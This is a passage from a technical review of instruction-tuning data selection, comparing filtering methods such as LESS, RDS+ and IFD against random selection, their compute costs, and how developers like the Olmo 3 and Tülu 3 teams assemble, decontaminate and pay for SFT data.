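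They trained over 600 models, using Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and Llama 3 at 8 billion. The pool held about 96 million tokens, and each model trained for one pass on between 2.5% and 100% of it. The targets were MMLU, BBH and IFEval, which tests whether responses meet requirements that a program can check. The 7-billion-parameter model computed the perplexity and LESS scores even when the trained model was larger, so scoring took less compute relative to training as the trained model grew. The table compares their estimates of scoring compute with the compute for one pass of training on the full pool, based on their figures for training compute per token.

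| Method | Scoring (FLOPs) | Share of a full pass, 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (words) | 10^8 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Embeddings | 4.4 × 10^16 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Perplexity | 1.53 × 10^18 | 34% | 18% | 3% |
| LESS (gradients) | 8.27 × 10^18 | 184% | 98% | 17% |

The BM25 figure assumes one operation per token, but the actual compute is also negligible. The LESS figure is probably too low. Yin and Rush derived most of it from running times, but LESS computes a gradient for every example at several stages of training, and each stage takes about as much compute as a full pass over the data.

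At 7 and 13 billion parameters, BM25 and embeddings gave the best results for the compute used. Perplexity and LESS overtook them only at 70 billion parameters, and only when the training set exceeded 5% of the pool. Results for Llama 3 8B were much like those for Llama 2 7B. But when Yin and Rush counted only the training compute, LESS consistently came first and perplexity second. This means LESS finds better examples, but for a 7-billion-parameter model the improvement doesn't justify the compute needed to find them.

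To estimate where the expensive methods start to pay, they fitted a curve to each method's results:

performance = P_0 + (P_max − P_0)(1 − e^(−λC/C_full))

P_0 is the score before training, P_max is the highest score the data can give, C is the compute spent on scoring and training, and C_full is the compute needed for the full pool. The constant λ measures how quickly a method's performance improves with compute. Extending the curves from the two smaller models suggests that selecting data by perplexity is worth the compute when the trained model is about 5 times as large as the scorer, and selecting by gradients when it is about 10 times as large. For a scorer with 7 billion parameters, those thresholds are about 35 and 70 billion parameters. The results from training the 70-billion-parameter model were consistent with this estimate.

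These ratios apply to one pool and a single pass of training, and more passes would lower them. The curve also assumes that every method ends at the same score once it has used the whole pool, so a filter can only save compute. If some examples in the pool make the model worse, training on filtered data could give a higher score than training on the whole pool, and adding random examples would never close the gap.

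LESS also needs less compute per model when a developer wants many specialised models, because the gradients of the pool can be reused for every target task. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, LESS matched the best alternatives when Yin and Rush divided its compute over 10 tasks, and beat them at 20. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 10 tasks were enough on MMLU and five on IFEval. A developer who trains one general assistant doesn't get this saving.

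### Pools of several million examples

Popular open models train on hundreds of thousands of examples or more, so a result from a small pool may not apply to them. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*. They collected all the data from the original sources of the datasets behind two open model families, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, for pools of 5.8 million and 4.8 million examples. They selected up to 2.5 million examples at a time and trained for two passes.

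In the first experiment, each method picked 10,000 examples for each of seven tests, once from the full Tülu 2 pool and once from a random subset of 200,000 examples. A larger pool contains more good examples, so a reliable filter should do better with it. The best method was RDS+, a refined version of RDS that compares each example with a few sample questions from the test. Its average score rose from 46.4 with the subset to 50.5 with the full pool. With an embedding model called GTR, used in the same way, the average rose from 42.1 to 46.4.

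Four of the seven methods did worse with the larger pool: perplexity, IFD, a second embedding model called NV, and random choice. Pool size shouldn't affect random choice much, so its drop of up to 1.1 points gives a rough idea of the noise. By that standard, only IFD, which lost 2.9 points, and choosing the highest perplexity, which lost 3.8, clearly got worse. The team did not have enough compute to run LESS on the full pool. By their formula, its scoring alone would have taken one and a half times as much compute as training on all 5.8 million examples.

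The second experiment is closer to what developers do. The team trained Llama 2 7B on a single set of 326,000 examples, selected for all seven tests and equal in size to the human-curated Tülu 2 mix. "Balanced" random selection takes equal numbers from each source where possible.

| Selection | School mathematics (GSM8k) | Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | Chat, LLM judge (AlpacaEval) | Average of seven tests |
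|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFD | 21.8 | 17.0 | 57.4 | 35.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 10.5 | 80.3 | 5.6 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 13.3 | 86.2 | 20.7 | 41.3 |
| Random, unbalanced | 18.0 | 81.5 | 33.9 | 44.5 |
| Embeddings (NV) | 28.7 | 89.1 | 17.9 | 45.3 |
| Random, balanced | 21.8 | 87.9 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| Embeddings (GTR) | 32.8 | 88.4 | 35.7 | 48.0 |
| Tülu 2 mix | 22.7 | 86.9 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 35.2 | 89.0 | 45.6 | 50.9 |

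Most of the filters did worse than balanced random selection, even before counting the compute used for scoring. RDS+ beat balanced random selection by 3.4 points and also beat the Tülu 2 mix. More than half of its lead over random selection came from mathematics, and it was slightly behind on MMLU and BBH. Balancing the sources, which requires no scoring, added 3 points.

RDS+ has an advantage over random selection because its sample questions come from the same tests that measure the result. To check how much this mattered, Ivison and colleagues replaced those questions with ones from other sources. With questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the average fell to 47.8, about the same as balanced random selection. With prompts from Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it was 50.4. They concluded that a good set of sample questions can generalise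 to unseen tests.

The Tülu 3 results weaken that conclusion. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 939,000 examples. RDS+ averaged 76.1 when it selected data using questions from the tests, but only 67.3 with Arena Hard questions, well below the 74.7 of balanced random selection. Random selection also beat the official Tülu 3 mix, which scored 73.3. However, the seven tests don't measure everything the mix is meant to teach. For example, it includes data on refusing harmful requests, which none of them covers.

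Ivison and colleagues then counted the compute, comparing RDS+ with balanced random selection at different sizes. RDS+ scored higher at every size, but once the compute for scoring was included, it was the more efficient choice only from about 326,000 selected examples. At that size, it came within 0.1 points of training on the entire pool. For smaller sets, most of the compute goes to scoring, since scoring the Tülu 3 pool took 87 GPU-hours and training on 10,000 examples takes about half an hour on one GPU.

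The formula may overstate the compute RDS+ needs, because it counts two readings of the pool when one should be enough. By the formula, selecting and training on 326,000 examples takes as much compute as training on about 2.3 million random ones. With a single reading, the equivalent would be 1.3 million. A smaller scoring model would reduce the compute further. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model selected the data for eight models of various families and sizes, the average score was 61.9, compared with 63.0 when Llama 2 7B selected it.

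This result qualifies Yin and Rush's more than it contradicts it. In both studies, similarity measures that take little compute did well, and perplexity from a model of the same size wasn't worth its compute. Yin and Rush did not test RDS+, and their whole pool was smaller than the training set size at which RDS+ became worth its compute.

### Rankings that change with the test

Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used smaller sets in *Chasing Random* but varied the conditions much more. They compared four filters (AlpaGasus, Deita, IFD and choosing the longest responses) with random choice in over 60 configurations, all on the original LLaMA 7B. The pools ranged from 15,000 to 196,000 examples, and the training sets had up to 10,000.

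No filter consistently beat random selection. Deita came closest, beating it in every configuration on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares responses, but not on the other benchmarks. The rankings also changed with the size of the training set. On Dolly, a dataset written by Databricks employees, IFD was the best filter with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who tested the filters on the smaller set would have picked the wrong one for the larger set.

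Results also differed between benchmarks. A filter's score on AlpacaEval was a poor predictor of its score on IFEval when the training sets were small, and the two scores were almost negatively related when the sets were larger. Random selection came last on MMLU but was competitive on a wider set of academic tests. Training on the full dataset beat every subset, filtered or random, on LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows an instruction.

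Diddee and Ippolito also drew random sets from the examples that no filter had chosen. Models trained on these sets did worse than the other models in most evaluations. So the filters do tend to pick useful examples, but an ordinary random sample already contains enough of them.

They also measured running times on one machine with eight GPUs. The table gives the minutes needed to score each pool and the time needed to train on the whole pool.

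| Pool | Examples | Training on everything | Scoring with Deita | Scoring with IFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 | 40 | 75 | 247 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 120 | 260 | 855 |
| FLAN (part) | 88,000 | 220 | 440 | 1,448 |
| Evol-Instruct | 196,000 | 1,620 | 1,000 | 3,290 |

In every case but one, scoring took longer than training on the full pool. These times reflect the software as much as the methods. Diddee and Ippolito trained for three passes, so by the FLOP estimates IFD's two readings should take at most 22% as long as training, but on Alpaca they took seven times as long. Deita's scorer originally needed 120 minutes per thousand examples, and switching to a faster program for running the model cut this to 2 minutes. Efficient code would make scoring much faster than these times suggest, but it wouldn't change how the filters compare with random selection in quality.

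### Scoring with a very small model

Scoring the data with a much smaller model reduces the compute needed for filtering. *Superfiltering* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to compute IFD scores for selecting Llama 2's training data. Scoring the Alpaca dataset took 8 minutes with GPT-2 and 161 minutes with Llama 2 7B.

The two models ranked examples similarly overall. The rank correlation between their IFD scores was 0.68 on Alpaca, 0.79 on a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, and 0.80 on WizardLM's data, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They agreed less at the top of the ranking, which is the only part a filter uses. Of the examples in Llama 2's top 5%, the share also in GPT-2's top 5% was 28% on Alpaca, 24% on the GPT-4 version and 42% on WizardLM's data, compared with 5% expected by chance.

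Li and colleagues then trained Llama 2 7B on each selection from Alpaca and had GPT-4 compare each resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on the whole dataset. A score of 1 means equal numbers of wins and losses, and higher is better.

| Selection | 5% of the data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Perplexity, GPT-2 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| IFD, GPT-2 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.19 |
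| IFD, Llama 2 7B | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.29 |

Scoring with GPT-2 takes so little compute that an equal-compute random set would be about 5.4% of the pool instead of 5%. Random selection did worse even with 15%, so Superfiltering passes the test here. The larger scorer takes more compute, so its equal-compute random set would be about 27% of the pool. It still passes, because even the full pool scores only 1 by definition, against 1.30 for the filtered 5%. Yin and Rush's curve leaves out this case, in which part of the data gives a better model than all of it.

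It is doubtful how far this result generalizes, because the comparison with random selection relied only on GPT-4's preferences and used a single pool of 52,000 examples. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, IFD did very well on AlpacaEval but had the lowest average of any method across all seven tests. On the four multiple-choice benchmarks that Li and colleagues ran, the model trained on the 5% chosen by GPT-2 averaged 55.7 and the model trained on the full dataset averaged 55.3, a much smaller advantage than GPT-4's preferences suggest.

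*Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent small-scorer method. It trains five copies of GPT-2 with small sets of added weights, and favours examples whose gradients shrink during training by an amount the copies agree on. On the two versions of Alpaca, it matched or beat both random choice and Superfiltering in 19 of 24 comparisons by LLM judges. Human judges only slightly preferred a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on the selected 10% of Alpaca to one trained on the whole dataset, with 44 wins, 37 losses and 19 ties.

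The small scorer uses somewhat more compute here than its size suggests. Five copies are trained for two passes each, or ten passes in total. By the 6ND rule, this takes up to 18% of the compute for one pass with a 7-billion-parameter model, almost twice what it takes to train that model once on the selected 10%.

### Newer models and pools

Yin and Rush trained only Llama models, and Ivison and colleagues also used them for their main comparisons. Both groups used mostly Llama 2, released in 2023. Several tests from 2026 include other models. They mostly confirm that random selection is hard to beat, though the methods that beat it differ from test to test.

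In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) separate two choices that earlier studies had combined. These are how to represent the examples (by gradients, internal representations or embeddings) and how to use their similarity to the target to choose a training set. They selected between 500 and 10,000 examples for a known target, and again found random selection a strong baseline. It usually lost to targeted methods in the smallest sets but often matched or beat many of them as the sets grew.

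With Llama 2 7B and a pool from Tülu 2, selecting examples by their gradients gave the best results on three of five tasks. The original LESS procedure, which takes the examples most similar to any sample question, did consistently worse than the alternatives. Taking the closest example to each sample question in turn worked better, probably because the original procedure can fill the set with matches for only a few questions. Some of LESS's poor results elsewhere may therefore come from how it picks examples and not from the gradients.

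These patterns were less clear on newer material. With Dolci Instruct, a more recent pool, internal representations and embeddings matched or beat gradients on the tasks themselves, and no way of building the set was reliably best. The team also tested Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. In some cases, even the strongest method did not improve on the model before training.

Nayak and colleagues found that models with only 135 million parameters could compute the gradients used to select a larger model's training data. If the larger model has 7 billion parameters, scoring the full dataset once this way takes about 2% of the compute needed to train on it once.

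They also prove a bound on how much the best possible targeted set can gain over a random one. Its main term shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where B is the number of examples selected and d is the number of dimensions in which the method represents them. The bound is consistent with the narrowing gap they observed but explains little of it. For LESS, d is 8,192, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers the term by only 0.04%. If the data varies along only about ten dimensions, as it might, the term falls by 26%. The theorem also assumes a far simpler loss than a neural network has. A more basic reason for the gap to close is that any two selections overlap more as they approach the size of the pool.

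*Overcoming Prior Barriers* (October 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B averaged 65.6 when tuned on 10,000 random examples, better than with any established filter in the comparison. The paper's method, PASS, did better still by dividing the budget among the capabilities that the target tasks require. On Mistral-7B, PASS scored 51.5 with 5,000 examples, while the best of the other methods scored 50.9 with 10,000. These results come from the developers of PASS, and the evidence for most of the earlier filters also came from their own developers.

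*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five scores that measure how difficult an example is. Selecting examples at random often worked better than selecting them by these scores, and training on a random half of the data worked nearly as well as training on all of it. In the project's experiments with Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on tasks that require written answers, selecting by difficulty always did worse than random selection. Grouping similar examples into clusters and selecting a representative set did at least as well as random selection.

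Neither Nayak and colleagues nor *Overcoming Prior Barriers* selected more than 10,000 examples, so their results don't test the finding that RDS+ is worth its compute when selecting much larger sets.

### Why filters fall behind

One reason filters can lose to random selection is that they reduce coverage. A random 10% of a pool contains roughly 10% of its coding questions, its Swahili and everything else, including subjects the developer never thought about. A score that favours one kind of example loses some of this variety. *Rethinking Data Selection* gives this as the reason random selection beat the difficulty scores.

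Ivison and colleagues' results show how much coverage can matter even when the scoring method stays the same. RDS+ rates each example's similarity to each of the seven tests. When the team cycled through the tests, picking the best match for each one, the model scored 50.9 on average. When they instead picked the examples with the highest average rating across the seven tests, it scored 47.9, hardly better than with balanced random selection. Similarity ratings were consistently higher for the mathematics questions than for the chat prompts, so averaging favoured examples that resembled the mathematics questions.

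Lost coverage does more damage when the pool comes from many sources. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reran several filters that need no outside judge on two large pools, a million examples from 16 sources and 440,000 ChatGPT conversations. Nearly all of them failed to clearly beat random choice, including some that had worked on pools of 10,000 to 300,000 examples. Filters based on quality had the advantage on small pools from one source, while diversity mattered more on the large pools. Selecting by length gave the most dependable improvement, especially for Llama 3 8B, and takes almost no compute. But length was also one of the four filters that did not consistently beat random choice in *Chasing Random*.

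Scoring mistakes that have little effect in a small pool can also dominate the selection from a large one. Suppose one example in a thousand is worthless but gets a very high score, perhaps because garbled text has high perplexity. A pool of 200,000 contains 200 of these, which make up 2% of a selected 10,000. A pool of 5.8 million contains 5,800, which make up 58%. The score is equally accurate in both cases, but the second filter keeps only the top 0.2% of the pool, where these mistakes are concentrated. This may be why selecting the highest-perplexity examples did so much worse with the full Tülu 2 pool. A researcher who developed the same score on the smaller pool would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

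The third reason is that biases in the judging made some filters look good. IFD scored 57.4 on AlpacaEval, higher than the Tülu 2 mix's 54.4, but its 17.0 on SQuAD was about 70 points below random choice. Ivison and colleagues attribute the good chat score to the sources IFD tends to select, since training on text from GPT models raises AlpacaEval results. SQuAD probably exaggerates IFD's weakness, because it measures word overlap with a short reference answer and so penalises chatty replies. On the other five tests, IFD averaged 35.2 and balanced random choice 40.3, so IFD's weakness goes beyond the style of its answers.

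A random sample is only as good as its pool, so these results don't make random selection a substitute for good data. People had already chosen the sources of the Tülu pools with some care, and the ChatGPT conversations came from a capable model. In the experiments with deliberately wrong answers, a random sample of a pool with 40% errors would also contain about 40% errors. A filter that recognised even some of those errors could improve the data much more than it could in pools whose developers had already left out the worst sources.

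## What developers do and what it costs them

Most of the filters above rank one fixed pool by one score. Developers more often choose sources by hand, have a strong model write the responses, remove those that fail simple checks, and use trial training runs to decide how much of each source to include. Ettinger and colleagues published the data and code for all of these steps with Olmo 3. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) documents an earlier pipeline from the same institute and gives some counts that are missing for Olmo 3.

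### Collecting prompts and generating responses

The Olmo 3 team started from public collections of mathematics problems, programming exercises and real requests to chatbots. For its reasoning models, most of the responses came from two open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter model had 2,268,468 examples:

| Subject | Examples | Source of most responses |
|---|---|---|
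| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | QwQ-32B |
| Programming | 669,354 | QwQ-32B |
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 358,915 | QwQ-32B |
| General chat | 89,854 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Safety | 89,642 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Other languages, tables and the model's identity | 103,868 | DeepSeek R1 |

The team checked responses more strictly in some subjects than in others. For its main programming set, it sampled up to 16 programs per problem and kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. It used simple programs to check whether responses met requirements such as a word limit. For most of the mathematics, the team made sure that solutions were complete but does not describe checking that they were correct. Any wrong solutions that remained may have done little harm, since Guha and colleagues, who compiled those problems, got no significant improvement from filtering out bad answers.

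The examples are less varied than their number suggests. The largest mathematics source includes each problem 16 times with different solutions, so its 752,997 examples cover only about 47,000 problems.

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues gathered 23.3 million prompts and used 939,344 of them, or 4%, for SFT. The share is this low mainly because 22 million of the prompts came from a single mathematics collection, from which they took 50,000. They kept about two thirds of the rest.

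Where the public collections were weak, they generated the prompts as well. For each prompt, they gave GPT-4o one of about 250,000 short descriptions of people, such as a machine learning researcher, and asked for a problem to suit that person. Varying the description was meant to stop the model from writing the same few problems repeatedly. This produced about 220,000 mathematics problems, 35,000 programming problems and 30,000 instructions with checkable requirements.

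### Discarding examples

Ettinger and colleagues then removed examples with unclear or non-commercial licences, unfinished reasoning or excessive repetition. They also removed requests that a text model can't fulfil, such as those for images, and some of the simple greetings. They did not try to remove every duplicate, because they had repeated many prompts on purpose.

Both teams also searched their training data for benchmark questions, because a model that has trained on a test question may remember the answer. In Tülu 3, a test question matches a training example if more than half of its tokens lie in eight-token sequences that the two share. Lambert and colleagues removed 11.3% of one set of mathematics problems this way, 5.4% of a set of real chatbot conversations and 3.5% of a programming set. Removing these examples makes the scores more trustworthy without improving the model, whose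 average score fell slightly afterwards.

Developers who start from raw text discard far more of their data. *LoKiFormer* (2026) describes an SFT set that began as 6.5 billion text segments. Simple rules left about 50 million possible questions and answers, and a search for those resembling a set of sample questions left 5 million. Further checks for quality, balance and benchmark questions left 2.5 million examples, about one for every 2,600 segments.

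A filter can also discard good examples and keep bad ones. *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) describes using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer a million questions whose labels came from older hand-written rules. The developers dropped the questions where the model's answer matched the label, as too easy to teach anything, and kept 490,000. But the model's answer can differ from the label because the question is hard or because the label is wrong. If 10% of the original labels were wrong and the model's answer never matched a wrong one, all 100,000 wrong labels would remain, and their share would rise to about 20%.

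### Settling the mix with trial runs

To decide which sources to use, Ettinger and colleagues trained an older Olmo model on a base set of 100,000 reasoning examples, then on that set plus up to 100,000 examples from one other source. To test two programming sources, they instead replaced the base set's programming examples with examples from each source.

| Training data | Average of nine benchmarks | IFEval (checkable requirements) | HumanEval (programming) |
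|---|---|---|---|
| Base set | 39.2 | 35.7 | 35.4 |
| Plus safety | 40.9 | 40.9 | 31.7 |
| Plus other languages | 41.9 | 39.6 | 30.5 |
| Plus general chat | 44.2 | 48.8 | 28.7 |
| Plus checkable requirements | 45.9 | 70.4 | 25.0 |
| Plus verified reasoning problems | 47.3 | 53.4 | 39.6 |
| NVIDIA's programming data swapped in | 34.5 | 26.6 | 22.6 |
| Olmo's own programming data swapped in | 36.9 | 29.4 | 30.5 |

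Every addition raised the average but also enlarged the training set, to as much as twice its size, so some of the gain may have come from size alone. The two swaps avoid this problem, and each lowered both the average and the HumanEval score. The final mix still includes about 114,000 examples from the first of these programming sources and 467,000 from the second.

The team included some of every source because each generally helped on at least one benchmark. With nine benchmarks, a useless source could easily meet that standard by chance. If it had an even chance of raising each score, independently of the others, it would raise at least one 99.8% of the time.

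Lambert and colleagues tested their mix by removing one part at a time and retraining the 8-billion-parameter model. Removing the mathematics data lowered its score on school mathematics from 76.2 to 64.1. Removing the safety data lowered its safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 but barely changed most other scores. The average over all benchmarks fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points, depending on the part removed. Five runs on the full mix with different random seeds stayed within 0.3 points of each other, so these drops are probably real. At 70 billion parameters, three seeds differed by as much as 2.6 points, so comparing mixes with a single run each could easily have led to the wrong conclusion.

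These tests show that a dataset on a subject helps with that subject, but not that the proportions are right. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, their balanced random selection did slightly better than the official Tülu 3 mix. Developers rarely publish comparable tests of their filtering steps, so their reports are good evidence of what they choose to do but much weaker evidence that each step was necessary.

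### Recipes from 2026

Some developers now assemble an SFT set without writing or generating any responses of their own. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon model tuned on 9,014,929 examples, all from 17 public datasets. The team converted the data to one format, dropped examples with no usable response, and removed 4,187 that matched or nearly matched benchmark questions.

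General tool-use tasks make up 40% of the examples in this set but only 14% of the tokens that count toward the loss, while mathematics makes up 13% of the examples and 29% of those tokens. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, the token shares are closer to how much each kind of task contributes to training.

After SFT alone, the model scored 90.8 on the 2025 AIME, against 84.2 for the finished chat model that the base model's developer released. It scored lower than that chat model on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, 68.2 against 73.9. Chang and colleagues conclude that varied, high-quality SFT data builds much of a model's ability, but they acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on experience rather than full ablations.

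Developers can easily replace synthetic responses when a better model appears, so the problems and their tests stay useful for longer than the responses do. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA reused the reasoning problems from an earlier model but generated new mathematics and science responses with Kimi K3, and new proofs with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ettinger and colleagues similarly replaced old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses with ones from GPT-4.1 for the Olmo models that answer directly.

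The NVIDIA team also generated demonstrations of a model using tools to answer questions about videos. The team kept those where the tools ran successfully and the answer matched a reference. When the wording differed too much for a program to compare, a demonstration passed only if the teacher model judged the two answers equivalent and reported at least 90% confidence. This left 14,169 demonstrations.

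*Motif 3* (2026) describes a way to aim new data at a model's weaknesses. The developers first trained a preliminary SFT model and used it to find which decisions tended to go wrong in failed attempts at a task. They then generated similar situations with corrected actions. This resembles DAgger, although they trained the final model from the pretrained checkpoint on the combined data.

Some sets are smaller. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a legal model tuned on 100,000 examples, 30% of them about law. Still, the general-purpose sets are much larger than Llama 2's 27,540 annotations.

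### What the machines cost

Judging short examples with a language model is cheap. Suppose a judge model reads about 700 tokens and writes 50 for each of a million examples, or 750 million tokens in total. Ettinger and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960 tokens per second on each H100 GPU. Running a model takes about a third of the compute of training it, so a judge of that size could process about 5,900 tokens per second on the same GPU. The job would take 35 GPU-hours, or about $70 at the $2 per GPU-hour they use to estimate their own costs. Models write more slowly than they read, so the actual cost might be several times higher.

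A commercial judge would cost more. At hypothetical prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, the same job would cost $950, with $700 for reading and $250 for writing. Responses with long reasoning would cost more to judge. The mathematics responses in Amazon's set average about 6,900 tokens, so reading a million of them would cost about $6,900. Generating them at the same prices would cost nearly $35,000.

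Training runs soon cost more than judging. The table uses $2 per GPU-hour throughout.

| Job | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a million short examples, 32B judge | 35 | $70 |
| One SFT run, Tülu 3 8B | 192 | $384 |
| One SFT run, Tülu 3 70B | 3,200 | $6,400 |
| Four SFT runs to choose a learning rate, Olmo 3 32B | 36,900 | $74,000 |
| All training of the first Olmo 3 32B reasoning model | 1.4 million | $2.75 million |

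This is why developers choose the data mix using small models and small samples. The Olmo 3 trial sets had at most 200,000 examples, less than a tenth of the final set. NVIDIA's trials are much larger. To compare two versions of a base model, the Nemotron team used an SFT run of about 33 billion tokens, roughly three quarters the size of Amazon's entire dataset.

Developers also have to evaluate trial runs, which for reasoning models means generating long answers to thousands of questions. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that evaluation used 10% to 20% of their compute while they were developing the recipe.

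### What the people cost

Companies such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI recruit professionals to write and grade material for AI developers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that first-half revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor has told investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

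A Chinese summary of that article, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million for the half year. The investment research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $3 billion by the end of October, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Mercor is one of several such companies, so the market as a whole must be larger.

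These sums pay for evaluations and the grading criteria that developers use in RL, as well as for SFT data. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) describes Mercor's business as both training and evaluating models, and the company is now selling the same services to businesses outside AI. In July it announced it was buying a startup that designs simulated environments for RL. Neither Mercor nor its customers have published how much of the money goes to written demonstrations.

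The contractors' share gives a rough idea of what human review costs. If contractors receive two thirds of what the customer pays, a contractor who earns $50 an hour costs the customer $75. CoachLM's experts spent 129 person-days on about 4,900 examples. At $75 an hour and eight hours a day, that would cost $77,400, or about $16 per example. A million examples would cost about $16 million, compared with less than $1,000 for the commercial judge. The $50 wage is an assumption, but no realistic wage would close that gap.

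Developers can save money by using an automatic classifier to label the data and having people label only a sample to test it. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes this approach for Apertus, an open model trained on a Swiss supercomputer. Volunteers labelled a sample of the SFT data, and the developers used those labels to compare several classifiers. They chose one based on Qwen3-32B and used it to label the full dataset.

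### What synthetic responses pass on

Developers have moved away from human writing in large part because of the difference in cost. In Tülu 3, a chat dataset written by experts and another written by volunteers together supplied 16,632 examples, less than 2% of the mix, though some of the other sources also contain human text. For Olmo 3's reasoning data, real users wrote many of the chat requests, but DeepSeek R1 generated the responses.

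A model trained on these responses also learns the teacher's habits, some of which are easy to find. Ettinger and colleagues searched for responses that named other AI developers, and for reasoning that contained Chinese political values or too many Chinese characters. Before training the 32-billion-parameter model, they removed further responses in which a model claimed to be something other than Olmo, and added 290 examples about Olmo's identity.

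False statements are harder to find than broken code. Developers can run a program and discard it if it fails a test, but no similar test exists for a history answer or medical advice. The false statements that remain after filtering are likely to be repeated across responses, because one teacher model wrote many of them.

Many datasets also contain responses from the same teachers. DeepSeek R1 generated responses for Olmo 3 and for several public datasets in Amazon's set. Motif 3's developers took most of their SFT data from NVIDIA's Nemotron collections, which contain responses from other companies' models. One teacher's mistake can therefore reach models whose developers never used that teacher directly, and combining several datasets adds less variety than one would expect from their number.

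Licence terms can also carry over from the models that generate data to the models trained on it. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an NVIDIA dataset generated with Qwen and DeepSeek models. Anyone who trains a model on that dataset and distributes it has to meet requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences. When Taori and colleagues released Alpaca in 2023, they ruled out commercial use partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models.

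Legal doubts can also lead developers to leave out good data. Lambert and colleagues excluded ShareGPT, a popular collection of ChatGPT conversations, because the users who shared the conversations had not agreed to their use in training. Two other datasets contained ShareGPT prompts, so they removed part of one and rejected the other.

Even good synthetic responses can stop helping. When Ettinger and colleagues trained their finished SFT model further on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, it performed worse. They took this to mean that the model had learned nearly all it could from imitation. The Qwen responses did help in preference training, where the team paired each with a worse response from a much smaller model.
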